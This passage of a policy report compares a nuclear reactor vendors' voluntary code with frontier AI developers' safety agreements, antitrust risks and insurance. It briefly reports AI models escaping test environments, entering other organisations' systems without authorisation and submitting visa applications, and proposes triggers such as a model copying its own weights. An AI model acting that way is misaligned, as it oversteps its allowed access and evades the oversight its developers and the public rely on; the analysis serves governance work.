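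Governments could have strengthened the code without running it. In 2005 Hund and Elkhamri, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Means To Promote Nonproliferation*, suggested a "Green Lane" that would speed up export paperwork for nuclear companies that joined an industry scheme. This reward would have given companies a reason to prove their compliance. They also describe the Kimberley Process, which certifies that diamonds have not paid for rebel wars. The industry helped to create the scheme, but governments enforce it, and companies must comply to stay in the business. That required public outrage and United Nations resolutions, and the reactor vendors faced nothing similar when they began drafting their code in 2008.

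A weak code can also be a reasonable first step. INPO didn't inspect plants in its first years, and Responsible Care went without outside certification for more than a decade. The vendors had less than three years of review meetings, which is not long to build trust among companies from six countries. But they spent those meetings improving the text and left the checks almost as they were. INPO's members faced a regulator that could shut their plants, and the law required chemical companies to publish their emissions. The vendors had no comparable pressure to strengthen their checks.

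## What have frontier AI developers already agreed among themselves?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have been making joint safety promises since 2023. As of December 2026, the three most important agreements were a White House accord, signed by six American companies; the Dumfries House Principles, which several companies helped to shape under a British foundation; and the European Union's code of practice, signed by most of the large Western developers. Only the European code has a regulator that can fine companies.

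### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company try to make each model misbehave before releasing it, to report publicly what their models can and cannot do, and to protect the models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

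In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and graded all sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

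This method can't distinguish a company that did nothing from one that did the work but didn't disclose it. The problem is worst for model weight security, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences in public. Still, nobody could have done a similar study of the reactor vendors, because their published summaries left out the companies' names.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and promised to publish safety frameworks setting out what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. One of the companies, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. In its 2025 review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, and Zhipu was not among them.

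### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act, a binding law, has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It sets broad duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, and leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission published that code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs had led the drafting since September 2024, with comments from about a thousand participants.

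The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only the most capable models. A developer that signs this chapter writes a safety framework, examines each model for four kinds of risk, and sends a report to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market. The four risks are loss of human control over the model, harmful manipulation of people, powerful cyber-attacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

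The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, has to justify that decision, and may go ahead with a model only if its risks meet that standard. It has independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The developer reports any serious cybersecurity breach involving the model to the AI Office within five days.

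Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply to everyone who sells a model in the EU. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to persuade the AI Office in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

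Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI, and the document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the company signatories were the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chip company Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and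 Elon Musk for xAI. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

It followed a series of embarrassing incidents. Mascellino recounts that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar escapes.

Each company promises four layers of control:

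- **Internal controls:** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team:** The team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
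- **An external auditor or evaluator:** An independent outsider also assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee:** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company acts on them.

The arrangement resembles the way a listed company checks its accounts, but a financial auditor compares the accounts with published accounting standards. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the developer's controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The developer decides what is intended, so it could choose undemanding controls, run them faithfully and pass its audit.

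The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could give auditors firmer criteria. But the four layers include no level of danger at which a developer has to stop. Five of the six signatories (all but Nvidia) had promised such a limit in Seoul. Under the accord, they promise only to fix the problems they find.

At first the accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed some on 3 December with the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that follows up the accord for the administration. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

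| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up the internal team, engage an external auditor, and publish a roadmap with dates for the technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim to" convene the board committee for a review of compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since an outsider can at least ask a company in January whether it has an auditor. But Stan points out that the audit itself has no date, so a company could hire an auditor on time and wait years for the report. The promise to "aim to" hold a board meeting is about as firm as the reactor vendors' clauses on waste, which commit them only to "seek to" act.

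### What happens if a company breaks the accord?

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord creates no legal duties and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he told reporters the companies would be "policing each other" because their businesses were at stake. The reactor vendors had relied on much the same motive.

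LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the December deadlines binding, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, which is the better description because no penalty is known.

The task force does give the government a way to hear about problems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system through which developers give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

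The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders then told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". They had no new rules to back this up and discussed none at their first meeting.

A June 2026 executive order also asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). AI developers can refuse, whereas reactor vendors needed an export licence from their own governments before they could ship a plant.

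AI developers have more to fear from the courts than reactor vendors did. In the countries that met the vendors' conditions on liability, accident victims had to sue the plant's operator rather than its vendor. OpenAI has no such protection, and it faces a class action over an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball reports that the plaintiffs allege a breach of a computer access law and argue that the system's autonomy is no defence. Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But lawsuits are a response to harm, and nobody would have an obvious reason to sue a company just because it never hired its auditor.

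### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles came about more like the reactor code did, with an outside convener bringing the companies together as Carnegie had the vendors. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts private discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks and published it on 4 December.

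The ten principles are very general. Thesis9's list in *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) begins with the statement that AI is "an essential engine of human progress", followed by "Prudence at the frontier is common sense". Under others, AI must serve people and the environment, power should be accountable, and humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Companies and governments should share its benefits and burdens fairly, and AI should expand fulfilling work and education. One principle extends the rest to the physical world.

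Each principle comes with "practical implications", some of which are more specific. One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. A journalist could hold a company to that promise much more easily than to a belief in prudence. Others are that children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation, and that data centres built without consulting local communities may not be politically sustainable.

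It is less clear which companies have promised anything. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers only to people who "contributed to the development" of the text, among them participants from those companies and Amazon. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the principles carry no list of signatories. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said that "we welcome" the principles, which is weaker than adopting them. By contrast, the reactor vendors each had to adopt their code formally, and Carnegie published their names.

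The foundation offers the principles as values and limits for judging choices when AI raises new dilemmas, and says it did not aim to prescribe a system of regulation. Nobody checks whether companies follow the principles or penalizes those that ignore them.

### Comparison with the reactor code

| | Reactor vendors' Principles | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles | EU code of practice |
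|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Carnegie's experts and the vendors, over three years | The companies' leaders, by Zuckerberg's account; no published timetable | The Ditchley Foundation with participants, in under three months | Independent experts with about a thousand participants, in just over nine months |
| Specificity | 49 clauses that cite more than thirty treaties, standards and other documents | Four steps on two pages; internal standards due in January 2027 | Ten general principles with practical implications | Three chapters of detailed measures, with reporting deadlines |
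| Who checks | The vendors, by describing their own work to one another | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | Nobody | The EU's AI Office, with outside evaluators for most of the riskiest models |
| What is published | Anonymous summaries | A roadmap for safety controls; auditors report to the board | The principles themselves | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to reduce risk |
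| Sanctions | None | None announced | None | Fines under the AI Act |
| Major absences | China National Nuclear Corporation | Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers | No list of signatories; Ditchley named no Chinese company | Meta; xAI for two of the three chapters; no Chinese developer on the first list |

The reactor code is far more detailed than either of the 2026 AI agreements. Its drafters could choose from decades of IAEA standards. AI developers have no equivalent set of settled standards, which partly explains why the accord leaves the content of the controls to each company. But the European code's drafters faced the same shortage and still produced a detailed text in under a year. They had a law to implement, and companies could not block the result.

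The accord provides for stronger checks than the vendors' Principles do. The vendors never appointed an outside auditor. If the six AI companies keep their promise, an outside auditor will examine each company's controls and report to directors who can demand changes. The accord doesn't require the auditor to tell the government, the other signatories or the public, so a bad report may stay within the company. At the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American utilities' safety body, a bad grade goes to the other chief executives, and the insurer can read it too.

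Chinese companies are missing from the accord, as they were from the reactor code. An agreement signed at the White House was unlikely to attract DeepSeek or Alibaba. A convener outside government might do better. The Ditchley Foundation, for example, held a discussion with Chinese participants before the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Chinese developers will sometimes join a voluntary agreement, as Zhipu did in Seoul, although publishing a framework proved harder.

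### Supporters and critics

The accord's signatories present it as a first step. Zuckerberg said that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do", and Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Amodei was more cautious. Just after signing the accord, which was meant to address AI's risks, he said that these were "very real" and that the means of addressing them were "still under discussion".

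In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation. But he thinks other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms less kindly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the race between developers drives them to make unsafe decisions, while the American public bears the consequences. He said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in that race would reduce the risks. Perkovich and Radzinsky had feared a similar race among reactor vendors, but AI developers release new models every few months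 and have much less time to check each one.

Critics can also cite Trump's own remark to reporters that it was "very hard" to have somebody come in and examine the models because they were so complex. If he is right, the external audit is the weakest of the four layers, since auditors may certify that controls exist without being able to tell whether they work. The companies can answer this criticism only by giving auditors enough access and time, and the accord doesn't guarantee either.

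Critics made similar points about the Dumfries House Principles. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed them but said recent cyber-attacks showed that companies could not keep acting as though they alone decided what happens. He also complained that governments had courted AI firms with incentives while the firms warned about their own products, according to Thesis9. The principles' defenders expect a more modest benefit, which is that campaigners and regulators can quote a public text when a company departs from it. That is plausible, but the reactor code was also public, and no buyer is known to have used it against a vendor.

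### Proposals for binding American law

The accord's text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In September, however, Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

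By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

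California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A promise that a company first made voluntarily can therefore become enforceable in California if the company writes it into its framework.

Pressure for a federal law is growing. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently set out what they think regulation should look like, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published an open letter to Congress in December calling for a standalone AI regulator, according to LaCasse. Democrats will lead the Congress that meets in January 2027. They would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to pass any of these bills over Trump's objection.

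## Which features of the reactor code could AI developers use?

No published work appears to compare the reactor code directly with the agreements among AI developers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover subjects such as the Manhattan Project, arms control treaties, the IAEA and the regulation of power plants, but the review does not discuss the Principles. Any conclusion about what AI developers could borrow from the code is therefore an untested inference from evidence about each industry.

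### Is the nuclear comparison useful at all?

Critics of nuclear analogies point out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has many uses. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and experts disagree about AI's dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a comparison can be useful even if the technologies aren't closely similar, because it can supply concepts, show which policies failed and why, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

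One of her examples is the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy. According to a study in her review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Chinese AI companies might well see a code written by their American competitors the same way.

Her defence works better for warnings like this than for copying a clause, because a company that copies a clause needs at least some of the conditions that made it work. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of the problem by comparing AI with civilian nuclear power. It deals with rare and very costly accidents, so its argument doesn't depend on any likeness between AI and bombs. The reactor code also concerns civilian nuclear power.

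### A neutral convener and expert drafters

Carnegie gave the vendors a meeting place that none of them controlled, and its experts wrote the first draft. AI developers have already had similar help. The Ditchley Foundation held the confidential talks behind the Dumfries House Principles, and independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice. But neither text contains detailed commitments that both American and Chinese developers have accepted.

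Independent drafters would be harder to find for an AI code. Carnegie could recruit people who had spent their careers regulating reactors. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that AI regulators have limited expertise and that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. If so, a convener would need help from the companies' current or former staff, and would have to ask them to declare their financial interests.

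Carnegie also took three years to produce the code, and an AI developer may release several models in that time. A convener would do better to publish a short text within months and add to it later. The convener should decide at the start who will take over if it leaves, since the reactor vendors' reviews apparently did not outlast Carnegie's involvement.

### Competition counsel in the room

Foley Hoag's lawyers attended every meeting of the reactor vendors and helped keep commercially sensitive subjects out of the talks. AI developers could copy this immediately by having an outside lawyer approve each agenda and stop any discussion of prices, customers or release dates. This is the easiest of the five features to adopt, but a lawyer's presence can't make an unlawful discussion lawful, and an agreement to delay new models would still be risky.

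In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in an essay that certain safety conversations between AI developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company did not intend to wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said that its work with Anthropic and Google had been under way for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

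On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

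The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement to slow down, which is different from an agreement to work on safety. But the case shows that openness, which would make a safety code more credible, can also give plaintiffs evidence.

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. Public safety is hard to count in that comparison. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence.

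One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case as a reason agencies and courts arguably can't weigh safety benefits against lost competition. The Chamber, a business association, had asked antitrust experts whether AI developers needed special protection to coordinate a slower rollout. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

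Besides guidance, the companies have sought a broad antitrust exemption from Congress and regulators that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the leading companies want to keep smaller rivals out. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that request safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

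Narrower protection has more support. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) backs a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, but the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit said that Congress had enacted none. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Evan Miller, argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

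The reactor vendors managed without an exemption because each company judged its customers independently. AI developers could likewise each publish and apply their own safety limits. This carries much less legal risk but gives up the coordination that the exemption was supposed to allow. A developer that pauses alone can lose customers to one that continues, much as GE stayed out of India while Rosatom kept building there.

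### A judgment about the customer before the contract

A reactor vendor is supposed to examine the customer's country before signing because it has little power afterwards. An AI developer usually has more power after the sale, since most customers use a model that runs on computers the developer owns or rents. The developer can watch for misuse and cut off a customer within minutes. It also has far too many customers to investigate each one as thoroughly as a reactor vendor is supposed to.

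The feature therefore suits a small number of unusual deals. A developer might give a government or a company its own copy of a model's weights, or let a security firm use a model with some of its safeguards switched off. A developer that hands over weights loses most of its control over them, as a vendor does when it sells a reactor. Handing over weights is worse in one respect, because a thief can make unlimited copies of them but not of a reactor. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download has no customer to judge, so such a clause would not cover it.

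The main obstacle, as with reactors, is that the company making the judgment also wants the sale. An AI code should at least require the external auditor promised in the White House accord to read the file.

### Warnings between competitors

Under Clause 5.4, reactor vendors warn one another of serious nonproliferation concerns, though no use of the clause is publicly known. A similar clause could still be more valuable for AI developers. A criminal whose account is closed by one developer can open another with a competitor the same day, and a trick that gets around one model's safeguards may also work on others. Reactor vendors need such warnings less because a government that wants a reactor negotiates for years, and the rest of the industry can see it doing so.

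Competition law is less of an obstacle to sharing facts about threats than to a slowdown, provided each developer decides alone what to do. Privacy law may limit what a developer can reveal about a user, and the developer's lawyers will worry that a frank warning could be used as evidence against it in court.

Trust between developers would be harder to arrange. Hatz describes research on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. A detailed warning about a model's dangerous behaviour could similarly reveal how its developer trained it. The anonymous clearing house that Hund and Seward proposed for nuclear suppliers would help, since a third party could remove such details before passing the warning on.

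### Regular revision

The reactor vendors revised their text six times in under three years, and AI developers would have to revise theirs at least as often. AI developers should probably also meet within weeks of a serious incident and let changes take effect sooner than the following January.

An AI developer whose new model is about to exceed a safety limit has a strong reason to argue that the limit is out of date, which makes frequent revision of the code risky. The developer may be right, because early limits are partly guesses. The reactor vendors hardly faced this danger, because their standards changed slowly and no vendor had an obvious reason to reopen a clause just before a sale. A sensible rule would let the group tighten a clause at any meeting, but loosen one only after publishing its reasons and an outside expert's opinion. The group should also revise its methods of checking,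 which the reactor vendors left almost unchanged.

### Three provisions redrafted for AI

Under clause 1.2 of the Principles, a vendor judges whether the customer state has, or is developing, the laws and institutions for a safe nuclear programme. An AI version could cover the unusual deals described above (the time limits here and in the next clause are only illustrations):

> **1.2** Before giving a customer a copy of a frontier model's weights, or access without the usual safeguards against cyber or biological misuse, the developer will have made a reasonable judgment that the customer has: (a) a named executive responsible for the model; (b) defences against theft that an independent assessor has tested in the past twelve months; (c) records of how its staff use the model; and (d) the ability to shut the model down within one hour. The developer will record its reasons in writing and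 show them to its external auditor.

This is more concrete than the original in several places. For example, an auditor can check whether the executive exists and time the shutdown. But point (b) is vague about how good the defences must be, since a bank's security might stop ordinary criminals but fail against a foreign intelligence service. The Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters could refer in their clause to an IAEA guide written for countries starting a nuclear programme. AI developers have no equally settled guide for judging whether a customer is ready to hold a frontier model.

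The warning clause needs triggers that an engineer could recognise without asking a lawyer first:

> **5.4** A developer will inform the responsible government authority and the other adopters within 72 hours of finding credible evidence that (a) an outsider has obtained the weights of one of its frontier models; (b) one of its models has entered another organisation's computers without authorisation; (c) a method of defeating its safeguards is likely to work on other developers' models; or (d) a user whose access it has ended was seeking help with a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. The warning will not include prices, contract terms or release plans. Each recipient will decide independently how to respond.

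The first two triggers are fairly clear and would have covered the incidents that Anthropic reported before the White House accord. Trigger (c) depends on a prediction about competitors' products, which the developer may not be able to test. Trigger (d) depends on what a user intended, which is hard to judge because a biology student and a terrorist may begin with the same question. In every case, a cautious legal department could use the word "credible" to justify waiting.

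Appendix A needs the largest change because its four events concern the behaviour of states, while much of the danger from AI arises inside the company developing it. The triggers in the table therefore concern the developer.

| Event in the reactor code | Possible AI trigger | Where it becomes vague |
|---|---|---|
| A.1: A state gives notice of leaving the nonproliferation treaty, or ends or suspends a safeguards agreement | A developer leaves the code or cancels its external audit | A developer could keep the audit but narrow what it covers |
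| A.2: Obstruction prevents the IAEA from verifying a state's material | An auditor reports that the developer withheld access it needed | The two may disagree about what was needed, and the developer pays the auditor |
| A.3: The IAEA finds a state in non-compliance | An auditor or regulator finds that a developer broke its published safety framework | A loosely written framework is hard to break |
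| A.4: A state tests a nuclear explosive | In a test or in use, a model copies its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control, or gives non-specialists substantial help towards a biological weapon | "Substantial" depends on the test, the testers and the comparison group |

Under the reactor code, a vendor consults its government and follows the government's instructions. An AI developer could go further by promising to pause the work that led to the event, inform its government, and resume only after an outside assessor had reviewed the cause. Each company would pause only its own work, but the companies would still have agreed in advance on when to stop, which could raise antitrust concerns. They would be wise to ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter before signing.

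The last row shows the biggest difference from the reactor code. Other countries' instruments can usually detect a nuclear explosion, but often only the developer can see that its model has crossed a limit. A developer can also avoid finding out by testing less. The code would therefore need a minimum schedule of tests and someone outside the company to confirm that the developer ran them properly. Research in Hatz's review supports the general approach. It recommends that AI developers decide ahead of time which events count as reportable incidents.

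Schuett and colleagues explain why better drafting can't remove all the vagueness. Specific rules are easier to enforce than general principles, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer and suit a subject that nobody fully understands. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles and adding rules over time, on condition that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply. A voluntary code with general clauses and no overseer would not meet that condition.

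### Differences between the industries

AI developers can draw on material such as the EU's code of practice and the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards institute, but it is newer and thinner than the IAEA's decades of safety standards. Kierans and colleagues call the NIST framework a strong foundation but list six improvements it needs, including guidance on avoiding "strategic overlooking" of known risks. The phrase comes from research on Japanese nuclear governance before Fukushima, where safety problems persisted although the formal procedures were in order.

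Reactors are also few and easy to see, and they need licences. If a vendor breaks a promise about a plant, it does so over years at a site that a regulator can visit, whereas an AI model may be obsolete before an auditor finishes a report on it.

The most serious difference is that the reactor code is built around a sale. Reactor vendors make their judgment before signing a contract, years before the reactor holds any fuel, but an AI developer can use a model inside the company for months before selling access to it. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that companies may use their most advanced systems internally to speed up their own research, with less and less human oversight and out of regulators' sight. In late September 2026, OpenAI said its agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that it was pausing training for a second time, Fortune reported. A code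 that began with the customer contract would not have covered either event, so an AI code would have to start with training and internal use.

Other differences favour AI developers. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, which makes free riding less tempting. These companies also share a reputation, and Trout writes that "an AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry. However, he also writes that the companies see their race for market share as a matter of survival, and a company that believes this may risk an accident anyway.

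A voluntary AI code might also have more legal force than the reactor code did. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if the rest of the industry does less. Kierans and colleagues give the example of a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. They argue that voluntary AI standards can therefore influence a court's view of what a careful company would have done. Because AI developers lack the protection that channelling gives reactor vendors, breaking their own code could cause them to lose a lawsuit. That risk encourages them to follow the code, but also to word it loosely.

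### Could insurers give an AI code force?

An insurer could make a code's promises a condition of cover, send inspectors, and charge careless developers more. Insurance can also make companies less careful because the insurer pays for part of the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect.

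Trout thinks this could happen with frontier AI, particularly for catastrophes. A developer may not have enough money to pay for a disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit does not make it careful enough. Young companies with confident founders may also underestimate rare events. Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together, to cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies typically exclude. He would bar a developer from meeting the insurance requirement through an insurer that it alone owns.

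Kierans and colleagues cite research that found insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly consider how well a nuclear operator governs itself, not only whether it meets the minimum rules. Good records of self-governance can improve an operator's access to insurance.

One objection is that insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to base prices on. If several compete for the business, they may charge too little and ask too few questions. Trout acknowledges that critics have found insurers doing this in other industries, and even encouraging clients to comply superficially or hide information. Insurance might also weaken the case for regulation if politicians believed insurers had the problem under control. Insurers also couldn't pay for the worst outcomes that AI safety researchers fear. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident, but Kierans and colleagues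 point out that the cap doesn't limit the damage.

Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund the research. He thinks the arrangement is unlikely to arise unless the law requires developers to buy cover, because a developer that disliked the insurer's conditions could otherwise go without it.
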